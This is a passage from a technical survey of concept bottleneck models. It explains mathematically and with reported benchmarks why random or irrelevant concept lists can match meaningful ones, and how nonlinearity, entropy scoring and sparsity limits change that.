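The average squared difference between this and $x_1-x_2$ is $\tfrac43$. Since $x_1-x_2$ has a variance of 2, two-thirds of its variance is lost.

### The average error with fewer random directions

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how large this loss can be on average when the concept directions are random. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the entries of $T$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It also assumes that the features vary at least a little in every direction. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is their variance in the direction where they vary most, the expected squared error satisfies

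$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2, & k<d\\[2mm] 0, & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

$E(k)$ is the squared difference between the output of the original linear classifier and that of the best classifier built on $k$ random scores, averaged over images and random draws of $T$. The bound falls linearly as $k$ grows and reaches zero when $k$ equals the number of dimensions.

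The proof for $k<d$ has four steps:

1. The constant in the new classifier can correct any difference in average output. The remaining error is the variance of the difference, $(w-T^{\top}v)^{\top}\Sigma\,(w-T^{\top}v)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features.
2. No direction has a variance above $\lambda_{\max}$, so this error is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w-T^{\top}v\rVert^2$.
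3. By changing $v$, one can make $T^{\top}v$ any vector in the subspace that the $k$ random directions span. The best choice is the point closest to $w$, which leaves only the part of $w$ at right angles to the subspace.
4. Normally distributed directions favour no orientation, so the subspace is equally likely to point any way. On average, it contains a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and a share $1-k/d$ is left over.

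When $k\ge d$, the random directions span the whole space with probability one, so the error is zero. (In the appendix, $\lambda_{\max}$ is an eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, so it appears squared, but the bound is the same.) For several classes, Srivastava and colleagues apply the result to each class's score and add the errors.

In the three-dimensional example with two phrases, $\lambda_{\max}=1$, $k/d=\tfrac23$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2=2$, so the bound is $\tfrac23$. The error calculated above was $\tfrac43$, twice the bound. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the average error over random draws, so the error for a single draw can be higher or lower. Keeping the second and third phrases instead of the first and second would have given no error.

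The theorem also limits the squared error in the class scores, which is only loosely related to accuracy. With 256 of 512 directions, the bound is still half of what it is with none, yet Yan and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy on CUB. One reason is that the bound is calculated as if the features varied as much in every direction as in their most variable one. If the missing directions have little variance, losing them changes the scores much less than the bound allows. Errors in the scores also don't reduce accuracy as long as the correct class still scores highest. With 64 directions, the bound is seven-eighths of what it is with none, which is at least consistent with the sharp fall in accuracy.

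The theorem applies to concept layers that are fixed in advance. Random phrases can also succeed in VLG-CBM, the bottleneck that Srivastava and colleagues propose, but for a different reason. VLG-CBM learns its concept layer from the labels of an object detector, which looks for different phrases depending on the image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that these labels can reveal the class even when the phrase is "bird pizza".

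### Why a few hundred directions can be enough

#### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, concerns the distances between points. Take any $n$ points and choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $k$ is large enough, a suitably scaled random projection $P$ into $k$ dimensions can keep every pair of points $u$ and $v$ almost the same distance apart:

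$$(1-\epsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2\le\lVert Pu-Pv\rVert^2\le(1+\epsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

The required $k$ grows with $\log n/\epsilon^2$ and does not depend on the original number of dimensions. For image embeddings, the lemma implies that images close together stay close and images far apart stay far apart, so classes that were easy to separate remain easy to separate.

However, the guarantee is weak for datasets of ordinary size. One standard version of the lemma requires

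$$k\ge\frac{4\ln n}{\epsilon^2/2-\epsilon^3/3}$$

For the 60,000 images in CIFAR-100, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma requires about 530 directions to guarantee that squared distances are preserved even to within 50%. This is more than the 512 dimensions of a ViT-B/32 embedding, so the lemma alone cannot explain why 256 random phrases did so well. The lemma's figure is enough for any arrangement of points, including the worst case, and real embeddings are arranged more favourably.

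#### Embeddings near a low-dimensional surface

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore use Baraniuk and Wakin's 2009 version of the lemma, which applies to manifolds. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface of any dimension. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a tube is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, the features a neural network computes from real images lie on or near a manifold whose dimension $m$ is much smaller than $d$.

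For such a manifold, a random projection preserves all distances within the tolerance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-p$, if the number of directions is at least a constant multiple of

$$\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\cdot\ln\frac{1}{p}\cdot\ln\frac{dVR}{\tau\epsilon}$$

$V$ is the volume of the manifold, $R$ describes how easily small patches can cover it, and $1/\tau$ limits how sharply it curves. The number of directions grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. The result also holds for every point on the manifold, including images outside the dataset, whereas the original lemma holds only for a fixed list of points.

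Preserving distances makes it possible to recover the original features, but on a curved manifold this may require a non-linear classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues give a small neural network as an example. Their random-vector experiments and those of Yan and colleagues use a linear final layer, so the manifold result does not fully explain those experiments either.

#### Exact reconstruction from fewer scores

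Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat a simpler case in which the manifold is flat. The features then lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, and one can write them as $x=Uz$, where $U$ contains $m$ basis directions and $z$ contains $m$ numbers. The concept scores are $s=\sigma(Tx)$, where $T$ is random and $\sigma$ is any function that can be inverted. If there are at least $m$ scores, one can recover the features exactly:

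$$x=U\,(TU)^{+}\,\sigma^{-1}(s)$$

The symbol $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by $TU$. The formula first undoes $\sigma$, then recovers $z$ from the random scores and rebuilds $x$. The final layer can apply the original classifier to the rebuilt $x$. The usual bottleneck has no $\sigma$, so the reconstruction is a single matrix multiplication, which a linear final layer can include in its weights.

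The earlier example shows the difference this makes. With three unrelated features, the phrases $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ were not enough to reproduce $x_1-x_2$. But suppose that in real images the third feature always equals the sum of the other two, so that $x_3=x_1+x_2$. The embeddings then lie in a plane, and the scores become

$$s_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad s_2=x_2+x_3=x_1+2x_2$$

Now $3s_1-2s_2=x_1-x_2$, and the error is zero with only two scores. The third direction is unnecessary because the images never vary independently in it.

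Real embeddings probably don't lie exactly in a small subspace, but if most of their variation does, a linear classifier can recover most of that variation from a moderate number of scores. Whether this is enough depends on the task. For example, the difference between two similar species might lie in a direction with little variance.

Results with real concepts fit this account. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB almost stopped rising at 300 concepts, and the number of concepts needed did not depend on the number of classes. Its method chooses concepts that reconstruct the image embeddings well, so it probably needs fewer than a random list would.

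### Do random phrases give suitable directions?

To explain their result, Yan and colleagues conjecture that the embeddings of random phrases are nearly orthogonal, but they do not measure the angles between them. If 512 embeddings were exactly orthogonal, the scores would be the image embedding in a rotated coordinate system, so no information would be lost.

Measurements of other text suggest that the conjecture is wrong. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the embeddings of captions in MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. In 512 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. CLIP's text embeddings therefore cluster in a cone, as do its image embeddings. The captions describe similar scenes, so the figure for random words could differ, but there is little reason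 to expect zero.

Other work also finds that CLIP's embeddings are spread unevenly. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) models the image and text embeddings as two separate ellipsoidal shells. However, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that CLIP's embeddings are much less concentrated around a common direction than those of language models that generate text.

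#### Independence without right angles

For the explanation to hold, the phrases need to be linearly independent, but not orthogonal. The three phrases in the example reproduce the classifier perfectly even though each pair has a cosine of 0.5.

Clustering can matter little, as a simplified cone shows. Suppose 512 phrases have embeddings of length one and every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.3. These embeddings are still linearly independent. They share one common direction, and a change in the image embedding along it strongly affects all the scores at once. A step of length one in that direction produces a total squared change in the scores of 154.3, compared with 0.7 for the same step in any perpendicular direction.

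The common direction is much stronger than the others, but the others are all preserved and equally strong. The classifier can remove most of the common part by comparing scores. In the captions that SpLiCE tested, subtracting the average embedding brought the average cosine similarity to zero.

Near-duplicates cause more serious problems. Suppose two features matter, and "red wings" has the embedding $(1,\,0.1)$ while "yellow wings" has $(1,\,-0.1)$. The two directions are independent, so a classifier can recover the second feature:

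$$x_2=5s_1-5s_2$$

But it needs weights of 5 and −5, where a phrase that measured $x_2$ directly would need only a weight of 1. The two scores are almost equal and the useful part is the small difference between them, so small errors in the trained weights have a large effect. Mathematicians call such a set of directions poorly conditioned. With hundreds of variations on "wings", some directions would need far larger weights, which explains why even 512 near-synonyms do badly.

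The theorem's average for fewer than $d$ directions does not apply exactly to text, because it assumes that the directions are uniformly random. Phrases that cluster together cover less of the space than the same number of random vectors. But CLIP is trained to match text to images, so even random words may point in directions along which images vary more than average.

#### What training recovers in practice

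Even with enough independent directions, the equivalence concerns which classifiers are possible, and training may not find the best one. Three things can prevent it:

- **Early stopping:** Gradual training adjusts large weights slowly. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes through the training images but stopped early when progress ended.
- **Penalties on the weights:** Schmalwasser and colleagues used a penalty that favours small weights and sets many of them to zero. This makes it expensive to combine many scores, and a strict limit on the number of concepts per class lowers the accuracy of random concepts sharply.
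- **Too few images:** With little training data, many sets of weights fit the images equally well, and the choice of phrases can affect which set training arrives at.

We can roughly estimate how much gets lost using Yan and colleagues' results. The table compares a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings with classifiers trained on 512 concept scores.

| Dataset | Image embeddings | Random words | GPT-3 phrases |
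|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.30 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.95 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet Animals | 75.31 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

Random words lose 1.90 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.86 on cars, although all three columns should be equal if the 512 phrases are independent and training works perfectly. GPT-3's phrases lose nearly as much, 1.75 and 4.82 points, so the losses have little to do with whether the phrases describe the images. They more likely come from poorly conditioned directions and imperfect training, which affect both lists.

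GPT-3's phrases kept a lead of almost three points on CUB, possibly because it has only about 30 training images per class. But the two lists tied on Stanford Cars, which has only about 40. LaBo's large lead over the linear probe with one training image per class is clearer evidence that meaning helps when labels are scarce, although part of that lead may come from LaBo's initial weights.

The type of nonsense can also matter. Gare and colleagues' classifier with 1,024 texts was 5.7 points less accurate with random strings than with real descriptors. Elsewhere in the paper, they used the ResNet50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so 1,024 texts would in principle be enough for that version. Random strings may have more similar embeddings than ordinary words do, which would make them harder to combine.

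### General word lists without trained weights

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) found that a list of common words can even beat concepts that a language model generated for the task. They used image networks other than CLIP and added a small network that translates the image features into the embedding space of a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors. The small network learns from the original classifier's predictions and needs no labels.

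The general list contains the 20,000 most common English words. Sammani and colleagues remove class names, their synonyms and broader categories, such as "fish" for "tiger shark". The next table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet.

| Image network | No concept layer | Common words | Generated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin V2 Base | 83.72 | 82.60 | 80.34 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 83.88 | 82.80 | 80.24 |
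| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 87.34 | 86.40 | 84.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 79.30 | 76.37 |

Common words gave 2.3 to 2.9 points higher accuracy than generated concepts on all four networks. Sammani and colleagues attribute this to false associations in the language model's lists. The way their classifier works suggests another possible cause.

Unlike the bottlenecks discussed so far, this one does not train its final weights. The weight between a word and a class is the similarity between the word's embedding and that of the class name. If $\tilde f$ is the translated image embedding, $C$ is the table of word embeddings and $U$ is now the table of class-name embeddings, the class scores are

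$$(\tilde f\,C^{\top})(C\,U^{\top})=\tilde f\,(C^{\top}C)\,U^{\top}$$

Without a concept layer, the scores would be $\tilde f\,U^{\top}$. The word list therefore affects the scores only through the matrix $C^{\top}C$, which stretches some directions of the embedding space and shrinks others. If the words covered all directions equally, $C^{\top}C$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the predictions would be the same as without the concept layer.

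Twenty thousand everyday words may cover the sentence encoder's 384 dimensions more evenly than a list of features written for ImageNet's classes. A trained final layer can compensate for uneven coverage by choosing different weights, but nothing here does. If this explanation is right, common words have an advantage because they are more varied, and that advantage does not show that they describe the images better.

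Some of the words do not describe the images. For the class "drake", a male duck, the most important words included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the sentence encoder associates "drake" with the musician Drake. The class "African grey", a parrot, was linked to "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania". Sammani and colleagues consider such errors negligible because they contribute only about 0.01% of the class score. But if 20,000 words contributed equally, each would contribute 0.005%, so almost any single word in such a classifier is negligible by that standard, including the correct ones.

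## Linear concept layers that ignore the concept list

The bottlenecks that Yan and colleagues tested use CLIP's text embeddings as a fixed concept layer. The label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues can instead build the layer on an ordinary image network such as ResNet-50. Because this network has no text encoder, the layer's weights must be learned, and the phrases affect them only through the CLIP scores that the layer is trained to match. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model can ignore its concept list altogether. They call this the linearity problem.

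### How two linear layers become one

Like a fixed layer of text embeddings, a learned concept layer $W_c$ combines with the final layer $W_F$ into one linear map of the image features $f(x)$:

$$W_F\big(W_c f(x)\big)+b_F=(W_F W_c)\,f(x)+b_F=W f(x)+b_F$$

The product $W$ has one row of weights per class, so the model is again a linear probe. If $W_c$ has as many independent rows as there are image features, the final layer can produce any $W$ by setting

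$$W_F=W\,W_c^{+}$$

where the pseudoinverse $W_c^{+}$ undoes $W_c$. Another list then changes both layers but need not change any prediction.

An idealised version of the training shows how the list drops out. Let $e(x)$ be the image embedding from the image-text model and $T$ the table of text embeddings for the list, so that the scores to imitate are $T e(x)$. Let $M f(x)$ be the best linear prediction of $e(x)$ from the image features, in the least-squares sense. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in $e(x)$, so its best linear prediction is the same weighted sum of the predicted numbers. Training therefore arrives at $W_c=TM$, and apart from constants the model computes

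$$W_F\,T\,M f(x)$$

The matrix $M$ does not depend on the concept list. If $T$ has as many independent rows as $e(x)$ has entries, $W_F$ can cancel $T$ completely, so all such lists allow exactly the same classifiers. These classifiers may be less accurate than a linear probe because $M f(x)$ can lose information that $f(x)$ contained, but the loss is the same whether or not the list is sensible. Tapli and colleagues train their concept layers by least squares. Oikarinen and colleagues use a different rule, so $W_c=TM$ need not hold for their models, but the two layers still multiply into a single matrix.

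Linear layers are the norm in this field. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) lists the main bottlenecks built on image-text models in a table and marks nearly all of them "Linear".

### When the list still matters

The algebra shows what the final layer could do, but a short list or a penalty on the weights can prevent it.

Every row of $W$ must be a weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$. If there are fewer concepts than image features, the model cannot represent many classifiers, so a list whose directions separate the classes has an advantage. Several of Oikarinen and colleagues' own models have fewer concepts than features. Their CUB model has 211 concepts for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, and their CIFAR-10 model has 128 for 1,024. Only the ImageNet model (4,505 concepts) and the Places365 model (2,202) have more concepts than the 2,048 features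 of their ResNet-50 backbone.

*Concept Flow Models* reports results for short lists of 400 concepts in bottlenecks with fixed 512-dimensional text embeddings. On CUB, LaBo's list reached 65.13% and random phrases 52.23%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 ImageNet classes, the figures were much closer, at 69.86% and 68.78%. The advantage of a good list depends heavily on the dataset. It may also depend on the training, since Yan and colleagues saw little loss on CUB with only 256 random phrases.

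A penalty on the weights matters because $W\,W_c^{+}$ may contain many large numbers. In the same paper's tests with 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, stronger penalties generally lowered accuracy. With the penalty that Oikarinen and colleagues use to make the final layer sparse, their concept model reached 43.68% on Places365, while an equally sparse layer directly on the image features reached 38.46%. The two figures should be about the same if the concept layer were redundant under such a penalty. But the difference does not show that the concepts' meanings helped, because some other mixture of the features might have helped as much.

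Oikarinen and colleagues also discard phrases that score low with CLIP on the training images, and phrases whose CLIP scores the concept layer reproduces poorly. These filters might remove many random strings before the final layer. Tapli and colleagues are right that the two layers can be multiplied into one, but their conclusion that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the list holds only when the list is long and the penalty is weak.

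### Accuracy with random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested the problem with two concept lists unrelated to the images. They built the first from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, using language-processing software to extract its nouns, adjectives and verbs, then removing words with similar meanings. It includes "magistrate", "mancipatio" and "bureaucratization". The second contains 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random lowercase letters, such as "yeoxs". They label these strings "random words" in their tables, but the strings are not English words, unlike the random words Yan and colleagues used. The relevant concepts were ones GPT-3 had generated for the label-free models.

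Tapli and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the image network and took the scores to imitate from SAIL, a 2025 image-text model that aligns separately trained vision and language models. They used two datasets, Places365 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ran each version ten times from random starting weights.

Linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with random strings or concepts about Roman law. A linear probe on the same image features reached 91.30%. On both datasets, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings had a negligible effect on the linear models. This is partly because both lists were longer than the number of ResNet-50 features, which is 2,048. GPT-3's list had 4,751 concepts and the random list had 2,500.

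To make the list matter, Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concept scores, the concept encoder:

$$\hat c(x)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A f(x)\big)$$

$A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear version omits the ReLU. With the ReLU, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points when random strings replaced GPT-3's concepts. Results with random strings also varied more from run to run on both datasets.

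The paper's abstract places the non-linear layer between the concept scores and the classifier, but the method section places it inside the encoder, before the scores. The difference matters because the class scores are then

$$W_F\,B\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A f(x)\big)$$

and $W_F$ and $B$ still multiply out to one matrix. The model is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. If $B$ has enough independent rows, the final layer can use the hidden units as freely as the linear model uses the image features. The algebra that explains the linear result therefore does not explain the drop.

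A more likely cause is what the hidden layer learns. It is trained only to predict the concept scores, so nothing in training makes it keep differences between images that hardly affect those scores. It must keep many differences between kinds of object to predict GPT-3's concepts, but it may need fewer to predict random strings. The ReLU can discard information that no later matrix can restore. The variation between runs fits this explanation, because the useful information that the hidden layer keeps would depend on its starting weights.

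The 25-point drop may overstate the effect of meaning, since GPT-3's list was also almost twice as long. All the scores in this test came from SAIL, so the drop could be smaller with another image-text model.

### Judging a list by its entropy

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept list before training a classifier. They compute an image's similarity to every concept with the image-text model, standardise the scores using their mean and standard deviation over the training data, and keep the 100 highest. A softmax turns these scores $c_1,\dots,c_{100}$ into shares that sum to one, and the measure is the entropy of the shares, averaged over all images:

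$$p_k=\frac{e^{c_k}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{100}p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is highest when all 100 scores are equal, at $\ln 100\approx 4.605$, and close to zero when one concept has nearly all of the total score. Lower entropy is supposed to indicate a better list, because a good explanation should depend on a few concepts that stand out.

The table gives the results with SAIL and with CLIP. The relevant concepts are GPT-3's for ImageNet100 and Places365, and human-annotated attributes for CUB.

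| List | ImageNet100, SAIL | CUB, SAIL | Places365, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally strong concepts that would have the same entropy. On ImageNet100 with SAIL, this number is about 39 for GPT-3's concepts, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. An image's 100 highest scores are thus nearly equal for Roman law and random strings, but much less so for GPT-3's relevant concepts.

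However, the formula measures only how uneven the scores are. Suppose one meaningless random string scored 5 standard deviations above 99 others that all scored the same. The entropy would be about 2.51, lower than for any relevant list in the table. Conversely, a list of 100 true and useful features that matched an image equally well would get the worst possible value.

The measure also does not test whether the concepts separate the classes. In a second version, Tapli and colleagues average the scores over all images of a class before computing the entropy. On ImageNet100 with SAIL, the entropy is then 3.738 for the relevant list, 4.545 for Roman law and 4.579 for random strings. But this version would also give a low entropy if "feathers" and "a beak" stood out for every species of bird, even though those two concepts could not tell the species apart.

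The results with CLIP support these doubts. On ImageNet100, the entropies for the relevant list and Roman law differ by only 0.001, and on CUB and Places365, Roman law has the lower entropy. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives results for four image-text models on three datasets. Relevant concepts had lower entropy than random strings in all 12 comparisons, but lower entropy than Roman law in only eight. The measure therefore seems better at detecting gibberish than irrelevance, although Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear across all models and datasets.

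Lower entropy does not go with higher accuracy across image-text models either. For GPT-3's concepts on ImageNet100, entropy is 3.660 with SAIL and 4.494 with SigLIP, but the ReLU bottleneck on ResNet-50 reached 85.56% accuracy with SAIL's scores and 90.12% with SigLIP's. Tapli and colleagues accept that no single threshold suits every image-text model and that each list must be assessed separately for each model.

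They also tried using entropy to filter a list of bird attributes mixed with random strings, which made up a quarter of the list. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. But about 25% of randomly removed concepts should be random strings, so these figures are more likely the percentages of the random strings that each method removed. Either way, entropy was only slightly better than chance at finding the random strings.

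### Information that a non-linear encoder still passes on

With the ReLU, accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 85% using GPT-3's concepts and roughly 25 points lower, about 60%, using random strings. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so the scores for strings such as "yeoxs" still contain a lot of information about the class.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of leakage. If $C_i$ is the true label for a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the class, there is task leakage when

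$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In other words, the score reveals more about the class than the concept itself does. A random string names no property of the image, so anything its score reveals about the class counts as leakage.

Researchers had found leakage in non-linear encoders before the label-free models existed. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributes it to "soft" scores, which can take any value and so carry more information than a yes-or-no answer. In one of its examples, a model uses the concepts "4" and "5" to tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset that contains no fours or fives. The paper suggests that the concepts may be irrelevant to the task if soft scores predict the class better than yes-or-no answers do. It also warns that yes-or-no answers may not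 always prevent leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) includes tests on two datasets whose concept labels, by design, reveal nothing about the class. A neural-network bottleneck with soft scores still classified these datasets accurately. With yes-or-no answers instead, accuracy fell to near 0.5, as it should when the labels are uninformative. Tapli and colleagues' models also pass soft scores to the final layer, so they could have the same problem.

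Schmalwasser and colleagues' reconstruction of image features from random scores can work despite a non-linear step, because it can undo a function such as tanh. This reconstruction is harder in Tapli and colleagues' design, because a ReLU cannot be undone and their final layer is linear.

A linear concept layer can also measure its concepts accurately. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained label-free models on Elements, the synthetic dataset of shapes, which includes labels for the true concepts. All of the models were at least 99% accurate on the classes, but they differed greatly in how well they predicted the concepts:

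| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 |
| CLIP's scores | 56 |
| DINOv3's scores | 58 |

The method was the same each time, so label quality explains the difference better than linearity does. Random errors largely cancelled out during training, whereas the errors of CLIP and DINOv3 (another vision model) followed patterns that the layer could learn. A ReLU would not correct such errors, and a more flexible encoder might reproduce them more closely. For the same reason, nonlinearity would not stop the leakage in Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM, where the labels themselves can reveal the class.

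### Training the model to copy a linear probe

The ReLU lowers accuracy even with relevant concepts. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues use knowledge distillation. They train the bottleneck's final layer both to predict the true classes and to match the scores that a linear probe on the ResNet features assigns to every class.

| Concept encoder | ImageNet100 accuracy (%) | With distillation |
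|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| With ReLU | 82.27 | 85.56 |

In the ten-run experiment, distillation raised the ReLU model from 82.27% to 85.47% on ImageNet100 and from 33.64% to 35.44% on Places365. The teacher reached 91.30% and 47.33%.

The teacher has no concept layer and uses whatever in the image features predicts the class, so a bottleneck trained to copy it may learn to do the same. Distillation cannot add information to the concept scores, because the concept encoder has already finished training, but it can teach the final layer to make more use of unnamed information that the scores already contain. In the linear model, where the choice of concept list makes almost no difference to accuracy, distillation closed 2.41 points of the 3.34-point gap between the bottleneck and the teacher.

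The ReLU model in the random-string test was the distilled version, and random strings still gave lower accuracy than GPT-3's concepts. Repeating the test without distillation would show how much of the roughly 60% accuracy with random strings came from copying the teacher. If distillation raised accuracy as much for random strings as for real concepts, its benefit would have little to do with what the concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues leave the question open, and say that future work must determine whether distilled models encode class information that lies outside the concept list.

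## Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision

Random strings and terms from Roman law can work in a linear bottleneck because the final layer combines hundreds of scores. One response is to limit how many scores can contribute to each class. Srivastava and colleagues call this the number of effective concepts (NEC) and recommend comparing bottlenecks only at equal NEC.

### Why a small budget exposes random concepts

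Suppose the best linear classifier for "red-headed woodpecker" has a weight vector $w$ with 512 numbers. Five random concept directions cover, on average, only 5/512 (about 1%) of the squared length of $w$, by the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1.

Training can choose its five directions from a longer list, but this helps only a little. Among 512 random directions, the five closest to $w$ together cover about 8%. A concept that describes the bird can cover much more. If the direction for "a red head" had a cosine of 0.5 with $w$, it would cover 25% by itself.

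If the image features already separate the classes widely, however, even a small part of $w$ may be enough for accurate predictions.

### The number of effective concepts

NEC is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_C}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and $n_c$ is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for class $c$. An invented model with three classes and four concepts shows how the count works:

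| Class | "red feathers" | "yellow feathers" | "black wings" | "a conical bill" | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Goldfinch | 0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Crow | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |

The NEC is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2. If every class used every concept, it would be 4. The size of a weight doesn't affect the NEC, so a weight of 0.01 would count as much as one of 2.1.

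To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the final layer with 50 different strengths of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. They keep the version whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the two match. They report accuracy at NEC 5, where a person could read through the model's reasons, and average accuracy over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

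Limiting the number of concepts during training also makes short explanations more complete. Many papers show only the five concepts that contributed most to a decision, although the model used many more. Srivastava and colleagues tested this practice on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions of their own model, VLG-CBM, but they had trained that model at NEC 5, so it had few other weights to delete.

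### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM learns its concept layer from the labels of Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text. The detector takes an image and a list of phrases, draws a box around anything that seems to match a phrase, and gives each box a confidence value. Srivastava and colleagues use it as follows:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class, as in the label-free method.
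2. For each training image, the detector searches for the features listed for that image's own class.
3. A concept gets the label 1 for an image if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise.
4. Concepts that the detector never finds leave the list.

They then train the concept layer to predict these labels from the image features, and train a sparse final layer on the concept scores. Some training images are crops around a detected box, labelled with the concept in that box.

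The detector is meant to remove features that nobody can see, such as "loud music", and to link each remaining feature to a visible part of the image. Srivastava and colleagues compared its labels with the human annotations in CUB. At the threshold of 0.15, the detector found 97% of the features that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct.

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the first figure from 99% to 87% but left the second almost unchanged. The detections that the higher threshold removed were therefore right about as often as those it kept, so the detector's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a feature is present.

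### Accuracy with few concepts per class

The next table gives accuracy (%) at NEC 5, followed by average accuracy over the six NEC values. All models use the ResNet50 version of CLIP. The random concept layer consists of untrained random weights, not random words, and has 512 to 4,096 concepts depending on the dataset.

| Concept layer | CUB | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
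| Random weights | 25.37 / 40.13 | 18.04 / 39.63 | 67.55 / 77.45 | 29.52 / 47.21 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 31.35 / 52.70 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 56.52 / 62.24 |
| LaBo | 41.97 / 59.27 | 24.27 / 45.53 | 78.69 / 82.05 | 44.82 / 55.18 |
| Short list for all classes | 3.63 / 15.25 | 3.77 / 26.65 | 53.72 / 69.02 | 14.64 / 36.70 |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38 / 66.03 | 59.74 / 62.70 | 88.55 / 88.63 | 65.73 / 66.48 |

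On ImageNet, the label-free bottleneck leads random weights by 34.8 points at NEC 5 and by 22.6 points on average. Its lead is also larger at NEC 5 than on average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a tighter limit does separate generated concepts from random ones on these three datasets. But on CUB, the lead is smaller at NEC 5 (6.0 points) than on average (12.6).

The fourth row shows the method of Yan and colleagues, which did worse than random weights on all four datasets. The comparison is uneven because their final layer connects every class to every concept. At NEC 5, all 1,000 ImageNet classes share the same five concepts, while the other models can use a different five for each class from a list of hundreds or thousands.

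One result from Srivastava and colleagues contradicts their conclusion that accuracy at NEC 5 is a good measure of the meaningful information in a concept layer. In a second set of tests, they replaced CLIP with ordinary image networks, using a ResNet-18 for CUB. At NEC 5, random weights reached 68.91% accuracy, while the label-free bottleneck reached only 53.51%.

The likely reason is that this ResNet-18 had been trained on the same 200 species. Its features already group the images by species, so even a few random combinations of those features can separate the groups. The ImageNet results fit this explanation, since random weights at NEC 5 reached 41.49% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's classes, compared with 18.04% with CLIP. A low NEC therefore exposes random concepts only when the image features do not already separate most of the classes.

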